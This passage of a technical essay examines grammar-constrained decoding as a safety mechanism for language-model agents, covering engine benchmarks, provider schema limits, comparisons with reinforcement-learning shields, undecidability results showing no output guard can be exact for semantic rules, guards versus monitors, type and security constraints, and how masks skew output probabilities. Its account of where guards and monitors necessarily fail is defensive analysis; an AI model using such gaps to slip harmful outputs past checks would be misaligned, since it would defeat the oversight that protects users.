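| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38 | 87 | 74 | 40 | 66 | 92 |
| Kubernetes | 56 | 92 | 78 | 58 | 58 | 100 |
| Washington Post | 40 | 100 | 97 | 23 | 75 | 100 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 69 | 63 | 6 | 41 | 100 |

OpenAI's high rates come partly from selectivity, since it accepted only 13% of the medium-sized GitHub schemas and 9% of the large ones. Google's Gemini accepted 86% of the function signatures and complied on all of those it accepted, but it supported fewer than 1% of the schemas in six of the eight collections. Both services ran their own, stronger models, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of the open engines.

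A low compliance rate can result from timeouts or from invalid output, and the rate does not distinguish between them. Outlines mostly timed out, because some common features, such as limits on the length of a list, took it between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process. When an engine times out, the application gets no output at all.

A second experiment does. The maintainers of JSON Schema publish an official test suite, in which each schema comes with examples of valid and invalid data. Geng and colleagues split each example into tokens and fed them to the engine one at a time to see whether its masks would have let them through. No language model was involved. The table shows in how many of the 43 categories of tests each kind of failure occurred at least once:

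| Failure | Outlines | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine could not process a schema | 42 | 37 | 3 | 25 |
| Engine blocked valid data | 16 | 18 | 5 | 7 |
| Engine allowed invalid data | 8 | 7 | 38 | 1 |

XGrammar almost never rejected a schema, but it let invalid data through in 38 categories. Guidance rejected far more schemas and let invalid data through in only one category. A developer who wants reliability may reasonably prefer XGrammar's behaviour, because a good model will often follow the rules that XGrammar doesn't enforce. Geng and colleagues call this delegating responsibility to the model. For safety, this behaviour defeats the purpose of the mask, which is to block invalid output even when the model would otherwise produce it.

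The compliance rates have the same weakness. Even without a mask, the small Llama model wrote valid output for 90% of the function signatures, so a rate of 93% or 98% partly reflects the model's own ability. The prompts also asked for valid output, and nobody tried to provoke a violation. The test suite is better evidence for safety because it checks directly whether an engine blocks a given string. But it uses only one tokenisation of each string, so an engine with a faulty token table could still allow the same string under a different tokenisation.

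All these figures describe software from late 2024, and some are clearly out of date. Geng and colleagues list string patterns, bounds on integers and limits on list length as features that OpenAI did not support, but OpenAI's current guide includes all three. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announces support for numerical bounds, alternatives and schemas that refer to themselves. Both services would probably have higher acceptance rates today, but it is harder to guess whether their compliance rates would stay as high with more features to enforce.

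### What the providers document

The current guides of the three large providers give these limits and exceptions:

| Provider | Unsupported features | Size limits | Stated exceptions and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Optional fields; fields the schema does not name; a choice between alternatives at the top level | 5,000 fields; 10 levels of nesting; 1,000 listed values | Refusals; token limit |
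| Anthropic | Recursive schemas; numerical bounds; string lengths; list lengths, except a minimum of 0 or 1; `oneOf`; fields the schema does not name | 20 strict tools; 24 optional fields; 16 fields with alternative types | Refusals; token limit; capitalisation of listed values |
| Google | Features outside a published list, which has numerical bounds and list lengths but no string patterns or string lengths | Google may reject very large or deeply nested schemas | Values can be wrong in a valid output, so applications should check them |

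Developers can work around some of these gaps. OpenAI suggests replacing an optional field with a required one that may be null. Its example code for JSON mode checks whether a content filter or a stop sequence has cut the output short. Google, the most cautious about meaning, tells developers to prepare for outputs that satisfy the schema but are semantically incorrect.

Anthropic sets limits because preparing a grammar takes computation. Each optional field can be present or absent, so 24 of them allow 2²⁴ combinations, or almost 17 million. Anthropic stops preparing a grammar after 180 seconds. The limit of 20 strict tools matters for safety because an agent with 30 tools must either leave at least 10 without a mask or split its work across several requests. Anthropic recommends reserving strict mode for tools where a violation would cause real problems.

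How a service handles an unsupported schema feature matters as much as how many features it doesn't support. OpenAI and Anthropic return an error, so the developer finds out before the model has written anything. Databricks, which hosts models from several developers, states in its documentation that its services do not enforce size constraints on objects and lists, so a schema there may contain a limit that has no effect on the mask.

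Helper libraries can turn the first kind of behaviour into the second. Anthropic's service rejects a schema with a minimum of 100, but most of its libraries remove the minimum before sending the schema and add it to the field's description, where the model can read it. Some library functions still enforce the minimum by checking the finished response against the original schema. Without that check, the model can return a value below the minimum.

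### The mask as a shield without an environment

If all five premises hold, the mask's guarantee looks much like the one that reinforcement learning researchers prove for shields.

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield by solving a game between the environment, which chooses the next observation, and the system, which chooses the next action. Each game state combines a state of the specification with a state of the coarse model of the environment. The game for the hot-water tank has 602 states. An algorithm computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it keeps the game inside this region.

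Masking fits the same scheme with the environment removed. The states are partial outputs, each move adds one token, and the valid prefixes take the place of the winning region. The test for an allowed move is also weaker because there is no environment to respond to. A mask only has to ensure that at least one valid continuation exists, whereas a shield must ensure that the system can respond to everything the environment might do.

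Neither a mask nor a shield forces the system to get anything done. A shield prevents only violations that show up after finitely many steps. An output that never ends contains no such violation, because each of its prefixes is valid. A requirement that something eventually happens is called a liveness property, and an ordinary mask does not enforce one. The theorem therefore has to assume that generation ends.

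### Differences in use

The file tool's call may take fifteen tokens, and none of them affects the world until the application runs the finished call. Until then, an engine can shorten or discard the output. In the tank, each action takes effect immediately, and an open valve has to stay open for three seconds. A shield therefore has to predict consequences outside its own output, which requires a model of the environment.

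A mask has no such model. Suppose a language model controls the tank through a tool call whose only field can be "open" or "close". Both values are valid at 94 litres, so the mask allows the language model to open the valve and overfill the tank. Another program could read the water level and remove "open" from the grammar in time, but that program would then be acting as a shield.

Shields are hard to compute because they need a model of the environment, and their guarantee holds only if that model is accurate. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) point out in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the computation needed to build a shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the environment. They instead compute the shield during operation, only for situations the agent could soon reach, but they cannot promise that the computation will finish before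 the agent has to decide. If the environment behaves in a way that the model excludes, a shield built by Alshiekh and colleagues' method stops blocking actions. A mask avoids both problems because it depends only on the grammar and the text.

A mask also normally keeps a shorter history than a shield. The tank's shield runs continuously while the tank operates and tracks when the valve last moved. A mask tracks only the current output, including every open bracket, and normally resets with each call. If the refund tool accepts amounts up to 99.99, the mask will allow a hundred such refunds in a row. Limiting the total requires a record of earlier calls, which the grammar of a single call does not contain but developers can add to the mask.

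Both methods must handle the case in which nothing is allowed. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this never happens with their shield, because every state in the winning region has at least one action that stays in the region. Könighofer and colleagues consider environments where some risk may be unavoidable. For each action, they compute the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps and compare it with that of the safest available action. The safest action therefore always passes, even if it is dangerous. An exact mask also always leaves at least one token, as shown above, but the remaining tokens need not lead to anything safe. If "read" and "delete" are the only actions in the grammar, the model has to choose one of them, even when it should do nothing. A developer who uses masks for safety should therefore include a harmless action in the grammar, such as "none".

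Masks interfere less than shields in one respect. Even a shield with minimum interference blocks some actions that would have turned out well. For example, opening the valve at 94 litres does no harm if one litre flows in and one flows out each second, but the shield blocks it because the flows could be less favourable. An exact mask blocks a token only if no continuation would produce a string the grammar accepts.

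When Alshiekh and colleagues place their shield after the agent, the agent can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. Greedy decoding with a mask does the same with tokens, choosing the most likely one that the grammar allows. With random sampling, a mask gives the same distribution at a single step as drawing tokens repeatedly until an allowed one comes up. The proofs of minimal interference do not cover the shifts in probability that add up over a whole output.

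Neither method makes the agent behind it safer. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake, some with a shield and some without. In most experiments, the strategies learned with a shield were less safe than those learned without one, even when the agents were penalized for every blocked action. The researchers conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs it when deployed. This evidence comes from one game, and masks are usually applied only after a language model has been trained. But the same advice applies to masks, because a mask leaves the model unchanged. Any channel without the mask, such as a non-strict tool, exposes the model's original tendencies.

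An exact mask is a shield in the full technical sense for a very small system, where the actions are tokens and only the form of one text needs protection. Within that system, it is correct and interferes minimally, as Alshiekh and colleagues require, and it always allows at least one token. It does not shield the agent as a whole, because files, bank balances and earlier calls lie outside that system. To protect those, another program has to track them and change the grammar before each call.

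## Why a valid form does not make the content safe

Suppose that an engine has no bugs, that all five premises of the guarantee hold, and that every finished output therefore belongs to the grammar. The output may still do harm. The argument has three premises:

1. A mask enforces membership in a formal language, and membership depends only on the characters of a string.
2. The harm that an output does also depends on its effects, on who receives it and on the circumstances at the time.
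3. The grammar contains two strings of the same form that differ in harm, or one string that does harm in some circumstances and none in others.

It follows that membership in the grammar does not settle whether an output is safe.

The first premise is the definition of a mask, and few people would dispute the second. The third is about a particular grammar, so a developer can check it case by case. It can hold even for a grammar that allows only "yes" and "no", if the question is whether to switch off a ventilator. The argument applies to every grammar except those whose strings can do no harm in any situation the system will meet. The grammar for a program that labels songs "fast" or "slow" is probably one of these exceptions.

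### The file tool without deletion

With "delete" removed from the ACTION rule, the model can no longer delete Anna's thesis through the file tool. But the path field still accepts any text, so both of these calls are valid:

```
{"action": "read", "path": "/home/anna/shopping.txt"}
{"action": "read", "path": "/home/anna/medical.txt"}
```

If the agent is answering questions from Anna's employer, the second call discloses the medical file, which the employer must not read. The developer can fix this particular problem by replacing the free-text field with a list of permitted files, such as `shopping.txt` and `notes.txt`. The mask then rules out the medical file, just as it rules out deletion.

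A fixed grammar cannot account for a call that is harmless one day and harmful the next. On Monday, `notes.txt` contains a packing list. On Tuesday, Anna pastes her bank password into it. The call that reads the file is identical on both days, so the grammar must allow it both times or forbid it both times. Another program would have to check the file and change the grammar before Tuesday's call.

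Free-text fields weaken the protection most. The schema for `{"answer": "TEXT"}` accepts any text that the model could have written without a schema, so a mask for it constrains only the JSON around the answer.

Valid calls are also often wrong. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) extends constrained decoding to models that fill in many positions of a text at once. On a benchmark of function calls, the method raised one model's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5%. Because the method guarantees that its output satisfies the constraint, the remaining errors, more than a quarter of the answers, were ones the constraint did not cover. These errors were mistakes rather than dangerous calls, but a wrong file name can be as valid as the right one whether the call is mistaken or dangerous.

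### Rules that no program can decide

A guard is a program that inspects a finished output and passes or blocks it. It can use any method, including another language model, so it might separate harmful outputs from harmless ones where a grammar is too crude to do so. Computability theory, which studies what programs can and can't work out, sets a limit that applies to every guard.

A set of strings is decidable if some program takes any string, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the string is in the set. Every regular or context-free language is decidable, which is why masks are possible. The classic undecidable set, from Alan Turing's halting problem, is the set of programs that eventually finish rather than run forever.

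The halting problem matters here because many agents have a tool that runs code. Suppose that the model may submit any program, and that the rule forbids programs that delete Anna's thesis. Take any program P and consider this one:

```
simulate P, without letting it touch any file
delete /home/anna/thesis.docx
```

The second line runs only if the simulation finishes, so this program deletes the thesis exactly when P halts. A guard that could always determine whether a program deletes the thesis could therefore solve the halting problem by examining this program instead of P. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no such guard exists.

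Rice's theorem (1953) states that any property of what a program computes is undecidable if some programs have it and others lack it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to filtering model outputs. It distinguishes syntactic rules, such as a ban on every word in a fixed list, from semantic rules, which concern what a text means or does. If a semantic rule covers the behaviour of programs and the model can write programs, no filter can apply the rule correctly to every output.

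Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and models write outputs of limited length. They point to malware detection as evidence that judging programs by their behaviour is hard anyway. They also consider syntactic rules, which a program can always check, but warn that a text can satisfy every such rule and still have forbidden content. Their one exception is a very strict rule that allows only outputs from a list approved in advance, which excludes unexpected outputs but makes the model much less useful. A grammar with a short list of complete answers is a rule of this kind.

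Whether a grammar makes programs easier to judge depends on what it leaves out. A grammar for all of Python removes only text that Python could not run, and the remaining programs can still compute anything Python can. But if a grammar leaves out loops, recursion and calls to outside code, and every remaining command finishes, then each program finishes within a number of steps limited by its length. A guard can therefore run the program on a copy of the user's files and see what it does. However, such a grammar also prevents the model from writing many ordinary, harmless programs.

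### The guard theorem

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, a preprint dated November 2026, turn these observations into an exact condition. They model a language model as a generator, a program that takes a prompt and a random seed and always finishes with an output. A generator is full if every finite string is its output for at least one prompt and seed. The forbidden set is any set of strings. A guard sees the prompt and the output and returns a verdict, and it can be:

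- sound, if it blocks every forbidden output;
- permissive, if it passes every permitted output;
- exact, if it is both.

Soundness or permissiveness alone is not much use, since a guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything. By the theorem, an exact guard exists for a full generator if and only if the forbidden set is decidable.

If the forbidden set is decidable, the guard can run a program that decides membership and block anything in the set.

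For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard. To decide whether a given string w is forbidden, we go through all pairs of prompts and seeds in a fixed order, running the generator on each until it outputs w. This search must end because the generator is full. We then run the guard on w together with the prompt that produced it. We need that prompt because the guard's result may depend on the prompt, and the result is guaranteed to be correct only for outputs the generator can produce from it. Since the generator did produce w from this prompt, the result is correct, so the forbidden set is decidable.

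If the forbidden set is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. Suppose instead that the procedure above, with some guard, gave the wrong answer for only finitely many strings. One could list those strings in a table and reverse the verdict on each. The corrected procedure would then decide the set, which is impossible. Since a sound guard never passes a forbidden output, it must block infinitely many permitted ones. A permissive guard instead passes infinitely many forbidden outputs.

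The same reasoning applies to masks, because a program can decide whether a string belongs to a grammar. A mask therefore faces the same limit as a guard that parses each output and blocks the invalid ones. If the permitted set is undecidable, a grammar that contains no forbidden string must exclude infinitely many permitted strings. For example, the grammar without loops may exclude every program that deletes the thesis, but it also excludes infinitely many harmless programs that use a loop.

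Whether a rule is decidable depends on its exact wording, as some of the cases in the preprint show:

| What the rule forbids | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Any text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| False statements about whole numbers that use only addition | Yes |
| False statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication | No |
| Programs that perform a given action within 1,000 steps | Yes |
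| Programs that ever perform that action | No |
| Messages that lead an ideal recipient to a harmful action | No |

The ideal recipient in the last row carries out any program it receives exactly, with no limits on time or memory. People do not, and Amer and colleagues state that the result is not a theorem about persuasion. It therefore gives no reason to think that judging a text's effect on a human reader is undecidable. That task is hard because nobody has a precise definition of the forbidden set.

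### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not account for how likely each string is, and most strings never occur. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite collection of outputs accounts for more than 99% of the probability. A guard that passes only the permitted members of this collection never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every forbidden set, even an undecidable one. But building it requires knowing which members of the collection are permitted, and for an undecidable set no single method can determine this in all cases. The theorem therefore gives no lower bound on a guard's average error, and a guard may be accurate enough for ordinary use.

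Low average error is less reassuring when someone is looking for the errors. Amer and colleagues put this as a simple product. Suppose that one use in 1,000 comes from an adversary, who then obtains a forbidden output half the time, and that each such output causes a loss of at least £10,000. The expected loss is at least £5 per use, even if the guard almost never errs on typical outputs. (These figures are invented, and the bound also holds for decidable rules.)

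Every deployed model also has a maximum output length, so it is not a full generator. A model with Llama 3's vocabulary that stops after 100 tokens can produce about 10⁵¹¹ token sequences. Every finite set is decidable, so an exact guard exists, at least as an impractically long list. A much shorter guard might also exist. Amer and colleagues prove only that, for an undecidable rule, no algorithm can produce the right guard for every length limit. They make no claim about the computing resources a guard needs for any particular limit.

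Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to any real model. Its practical use is to show that no company can truthfully claim its filter will catch every harmful program and block no harmless one, for programs of any length. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of adversary. A developer who uses a mask can make a stronger promise, but only about whether the output fits the grammar.

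### Guards and monitors

A guard checks a program before it runs. A monitor checks the program's actions just before it performs them and can stop it. In the thesis example, a guard would have to predict whether the simulation of P ever finishes. A monitor can let the simulation run and stop the program if it reaches its second line and tries to delete the file. If P runs forever, the program never reaches that line, so the monitor doesn't need to act.

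Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden action sequences is decidable. When the rule names specific harmful actions, this set is decidable because a program can check a sequence for them. The monitor then prevents every harmful action and stops no program before it attempts one. It must see every action and be able to stop it in time, and someone must list the harmful actions in advance. These conditions are hard to meet for a whole computer but reasonable for an agent that can act only through a few tools.

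A monitor loses this advantage when the harm is in a text. Suppose a rule forbids sending emails that contain harmful programs. The monitor can detect the request to send an email, but to decide whether to allow it, the monitor must determine whether the program inside is harmful. A guard faces the same problem, so the same undecidability result applies.

A mask checks only text, like a guard, but acts at every step, like a monitor. How much protection it gives depends on how directly the text determines the effect. In the file tool, the word "delete" in the action field leads directly to a deletion, so removing the word from the grammar blocks deletions through that tool, as a monitor would. In a tool that runs programs, a deletion may result from a long computation, and the program's text reveals little about it. A developer who relies on masks for protection should therefore prefer many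 narrow tools, with one known effect for each action word, to a single tool that runs arbitrary code. Checks at execution time can cover what the masks miss.

### Type-constrained code generation

The grammars so far have been simple, and a defender of constrained decoding could object that constraints can express much more than syntax. A decoder can test any property of a partial output that a program can check quickly enough during decoding. For example, most programming languages have a type system, a set of rules about which kinds of value can be used where. In TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, a function that expects text will not accept a number.

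*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) enforces type rules during generation. Only about 6% of the compilation errors in the models' code were syntax errors, and the other 94% were type errors. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. A context-free grammar would allow a comma or a closing bracket here. The type-constrained decoder tracks every variable's type and searches for operations that would turn a number into a string. It finds `.toString()`, so it allows a full stop and forbids the comma.

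These checks are slow, so the decoder draws a token, tests it, and draws again only if the test fails, rather than testing the whole vocabulary. With the smallest model, the first token drawn passed 99.4% of the time.

When the models wrote programs from a description, type constraints reduced the number that failed to compile by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. Enforcing syntax alone, even perfectly, would have reduced it by at most 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by much less, a relative increase of 3.5% on average. Mündler and colleagues had implemented only part of TypeScript, so they kept every program that compiled without the constraint and regenerated only the failures. They did this to imitate a complete implementation, but it also meant that the constraint could not spoil a program that already compiled.

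Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same method on the same six models but applied the constraint to every program. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed all tests on HumanEval. The 2025 columns come from Mündler and colleagues and the 2026 columns from Biagiola and colleagues, at their lowest level of randomness:

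| Model | 2025: no constraint | 2025: failures regenerated | 2026: no constraint | 2026: constraint throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 68.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 72.3 |

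The constraint helped every model in the first test and hurt every model in the second. It even reduced the share of Qwen's programs that compiled, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because some ran out of time or tokens.

Biagiola and colleagues trace the damage to over-blocking. The decoder does not support some TypeScript features, such as calling a function above its definition. Of 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without a constraint and the real compiler accepted, the decoder's type checker rejected 982, or 23%. In the terms of the guard theorem, the checker is close to sound but far from permissive. Under the theorem, such errors must exist for undecidable rules, but only the measurement shows how often they occurred in this one system, where missing features were the main cause.

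A constraint can turn a correct program into one that is valid but wrong. In one example, the task was to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. The correct program called `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript permits but the decoder does not. After writing `is`, the constrained model could continue only with the name of an existing function, so it wrote `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is "not a number". The resulting program had correct syntax and types and compiled, but it counted the wrong thing.

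A constraint that covers the whole language avoids this problem. Biagiola and colleagues also tested TOML, a settings-file format simple enough for a decoder to cover completely. With complete coverage, constrained decoding beat unconstrained decoding by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they deliberately removed features from the constraint, performance fell by as much as 97%. For TypeScript, they instead trained two models to write programs that the decoder accepts. This closed the gap on HumanEval for the smaller model and narrowed it to about 5 points for Qwen.

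Types rule out errors that no context-free grammar can. If a tool had one type for public files and another for private ones, a type-constrained decoder could keep them apart. But someone has to define those types and assign each file to one, because the ordinary type "text" covers both.

### Constraints for secure code

Type systems exist to prevent mistakes in general. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, aimed directly at security. They assembled 91 programming tasks in C, C++ and Python that tempt a model into known weaknesses, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. For each task they wrote constraints by hand, as phrases that the program must contain or must avoid. One constraint asks for `snprintf`, which limits how much text it writes, instead of the riskier `sprintf`. Another is a template for checking that an index lies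 within an array:

`if ({i} >= 0 && {i} < {size})`

According to Fu and colleagues, an undergraduate course in security is enough preparation for writing such constraints.

Unlike a mask, their decoder tracks several partial programs at once, avoids tokens that might lead to a forbidden phrase, and inserts tokens from the required phrases into some of the candidates. It does not always satisfy the constraints, so the researchers generated programs for each task until 10 did, up to a limit of 100. They tested each program for correctness and checked it for weaknesses with two automatic analysers, counting it as secure only if neither found one.

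Adding constraints to the search method raised the share of CodeLlama 34B programs that were both correct and secure from 48.99% to 60.85%. GPT-4 without constraints reached 47.45%. The share of correct programs, secure or not, fell from 81.65% to 69.84%. With constraints, about 39% of attempts still failed on correctness, security or both (a task counted as zero if no program satisfied its constraints).

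Some of the failures are to be expected, because requiring `snprintf` constrains only the program's text, and security depends on what the program does. Fu and colleagues give the example of a pointer, a variable that holds either a memory address or null, which means no address. A program must check for null before it uses the pointer. If the check comes afterwards, the code contains the required phrase but is still unprotected. A stricter constraint could require the right order, but someone would then have to formalise that order, as well as the cases that need a different check.

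This partly answers the objection about richer constraints. Each refinement replaces the grammar with a smaller language that contains fewer harmful strings. The argument from form to content still applies to the smaller language, but its third premise may fail there if the grammar's author has fully specified the relevant harm. That is realistic for a file tool with three actions and a known list of files, at least while the contents of the files stay the same. For general-purpose code, even specialists have only partial definitions of security, and a decoder can enforce only the written parts that it can check in an unfinished program.

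### Trust in the author of the grammar

A mask enforces whatever grammar it receives. If the ACTION rule is `ACTION → delete`, the mask forces every completed call to be a deletion, as reliably as the earlier rule prevented one. It does so even if the model would otherwise have read the file or made no call, so a good model cannot correct for a bad grammar.

Mistakes are a more common danger than malice. A medical service might sort patients' messages by urgency, using a grammar that allows only "low" and "medium". The developer may have left out "high" because another system was supposed to handle emergencies. If that system fails, the model cannot report an emergency in this field, however clearly it recognises one. Amer and colleagues observe that "successful enforcement cannot validate the purpose it serves", and that blocking more is not automatically safer, because a restriction can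 suppress a warning or a remedy.

A grammar rarely has a single author. A developer writes the schema, a library may alter it, and the provider's engine translates it into a grammar. If the grammar is the only thing preventing an agent from deleting files, anyone who can edit the grammar can restore that ability. An organisation should therefore control changes to the grammar as strictly as it controls permission to delete the files, and record who makes those changes. It also needs someone with the authority to correct the grammar when it turns out to forbid something necessary.

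## How masking changes the model's probabilities

A grammar determines only which outputs are possible. How often each one occurs depends on the model and on how the decoder removes invalid outputs. The two natural ways to remove them lead to different probabilities.

### The conditional and the masked distribution

A decoder can let the model write a whole output without a mask, discard it if it is invalid, and try again until a valid one appears. Statisticians call this rejection sampling. It preserves the relative probabilities of the valid outputs, so if one was twice as likely as another, it still is. The result is the conditional distribution. If Z is the total probability that the unmasked model gives to all valid outputs, each valid output w has the probability

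c(w) = p(w) / Z

A mask works token by token and produces the masked distribution. At each step, the decoder divides by the total probability of the tokens allowed there. If these totals are a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, then

m(w) = p(w) / (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

Z is the same for every output, but the product depends on the output's path through the grammar. If the model gives most of its probability to forbidden tokens along that path, the product is small, and masking makes the output much more likely.

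*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), written by a team that includes two of GreatGramma's developers, argues that a decoder should aim for the conditional distribution. Rejection sampling achieves this but is often far too slow. If one in a million of the model's outputs is valid, the decoder needs a million attempts on average.

### Seventeen strings

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a small example from Park and colleagues. The model writes strings of five binary digits, and each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar accepts all 16 strings that start with 1 but only one that starts with 0, which is 00000, so 17 of the 32 possible strings are valid.

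| Output | Unmasked model | Conditional | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| Each of the other 15 strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

The mask allows both digits at the first step, so the model writes 0 half of the time. After a first 0, the mask forbids 1 at every later step, so the output must be 00000. In the formula, the first total is 1 and the other four are 1/2 each, so dividing 1/32 by their product, 1/16, gives 1/2. The 15 invalid strings had a combined probability of 15/32, and masking gives all of it to 00000. Rejection sampling would share it equally among the 17 valid strings.

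The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. Here the difference is largest for the event "the output is 00000", so the distance is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44.

Park and colleagues tried the same grammar on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends with 1. About 90% of the strings ended with 1 without the mask, but only 30% did with it. The model started with 0 roughly half of the time, and the grammar then forced it to write 00000, so at most about 50% of the strings could end with 1. The prompt did not mention a length, so the model may also not have treated the fifth digit as the last.

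### Future validity

To sample from the conditional distribution one token at a time, a decoder has to correct the model's probabilities at each step. Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let h(s) be the probability that the unmasked model, having written s, would go on to complete a valid output, and let sv be s followed by the token v. The probability that the model writes v next and then completes a valid output is p(v | s) × h(sv). Dividing by the probability of a valid output gives the probability of v among valid outputs:

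c(v | s) = p(v | s) × h(sv) / h(s)

The divisor h(s) is the same for every token, so the only correction that differs between tokens is h(sv). *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls h(sv) the future validity of v.

In the example, the future validity of a first 0 is 1/16, because four more zeros must follow. The future validity of a first 1 is 1. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is therefore (1/2 × 1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. Masking amounts to setting h to 1 for every allowed token and to 0 for every forbidden one. It accounts for whether a valid continuation exists, but not for how likely the model is to write one.

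Mathematicians call this kind of correction a Doob transform, or h-transform, after Joseph Doob. It multiplies the probability of each step by the value of a function h after the step and divides by the value before it. The new probabilities add up to 1 only if h at each point equals its average one step later, weighted by the original probabilities. Future validity meets this requirement. At the start of the example, the average is 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1, or 17/32, which is the model's chance of writing a valid string. Over a whole output, every value of h except the first and last appears once as a multiplier and once as a divisor, so these values cancel, leaving p(w) / Z, the conditional distribution.

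The formula also shows when a mask needs no correction. Masked probabilities are proportional to p(v | s), and conditional ones to p(v | s) × h(sv). Alpay and Senturk prove, as do Nie and colleagues, that the two agree at a step if and only if every allowed token v has the same future validity h(sv). The mask would be exact at that step even if each allowed token led to a valid output only once in a thousand attempts. For the probabilities of whole outputs to be exact, the condition has to hold at every step the decoder can reach.

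### When the likeliest continuation is forbidden

The two distributions can differ far more when the model begins an action that the grammar does not contain. Suppose that a file tool has the actions `copy` and `move_to_trash`, and a user asks the agent to archive some old notes. The model starts with `move_to_` with a probability of 0.6 and with `copy` with a probability of 0.4. After `move_to_`, it gives 98% to `archive`, which the grammar forbids, and the remaining 2% to `trash`. (The figures are invented, and the rest of the call is always valid.)

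| Action | Unmasked model | Conditional | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move_to_archive` | 0.588 | 0 | 0 |
| `move_to_trash` | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.6 |
| `copy` | 0.4 | 0.971 | 0.4 |

The mask allows both first tokens because both are valid. After `move_to_`, only `trash` is left, and renormalising raises its probability from 2% to 100%. The decoder cannot go back to `copy`, the model's clear second choice. The agent therefore throws the notes away 60% of the time instead of about 3%. With greedy decoding it would do so every time, because `move_to_` is the likelier first token.

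*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which a model had to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix with version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library. The model's most likely output was `matrix_rank`, the function's name in older versions, followed by the correct new name, `linalg.matrix_rank`. The mask allowed the model to begin with `matrix_` because other functions start that way. The model then gave `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the mask forbade it. As a result, the model usually produced `matrix_power`, which multiplies a matrix by itself. The probability of `matrix_power` rose from 0.20% to 57.70%, while that of the correct name rose only from 19.21% to 20.12%.

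Renormalising a small remainder does not in itself cause distortion. Suppose the model gives 98% to a forbidden `write` as the first token of the action, and 1% each to `read` and `delete`. Masking raises both to 50%. If the two have the same future validity, rejection sampling also gives each 50%. Distortion arises in the archive example because the 98% comes after a choice between branches, and the mask does not reduce the probability of the branch that led there.

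The same distinction applies to required punctuation. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker et al., 2026) describes a task that requires a JSON answer, where the model is much more likely to begin with a word such as "Ok" than with an opening brace. If the brace is the only allowed token, every valid output starts with it, so masking makes them all more likely by the same factor. Requiring the brace therefore does not make the masked distribution differ from the conditional one, although forcing unlikely text on a model can affect its answer in other ways.

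Reddy and colleagues measure how far masking moves the model from its original distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. They show that at any single step, masking makes the smallest change that removes the forbidden tokens. Over a whole string, the total change can still be larger than necessary. For the 17 strings, the divergence from the unmasked model is 2 bits for the masked distribution and 0.91 bits for the conditional one.

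### Valid outputs never become less likely

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) defend masking with a short proof in *Constrained Decoding*. Each total aₜ is at most 1, so dividing a probability by it cannot make that probability smaller. A valid output is therefore at least as likely with the mask as without it, given the same prompt and the same prior reasoning, if any. If the correct answer is valid, the mask cannot reduce the model's chance of giving it. Masking does not affect a model that already follows the format perfectly.

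This is compatible with the Mixtral result, where strings ending with 1 fell from 90% to 30%, because Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with the unmasked model, while Park and colleagues compare it with the conditional distribution. Most of the original 90% presumably consisted of strings with the wrong length, which the grammar forbids. The valid strings ending with 1 kept at least their original probability, but they received too little of the probability that the mask took from invalid strings to match the conditional distribution.

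If the grammar allows a harmful output, masking never makes it less likely and may make it many times more likely, as with `move_to_trash`.

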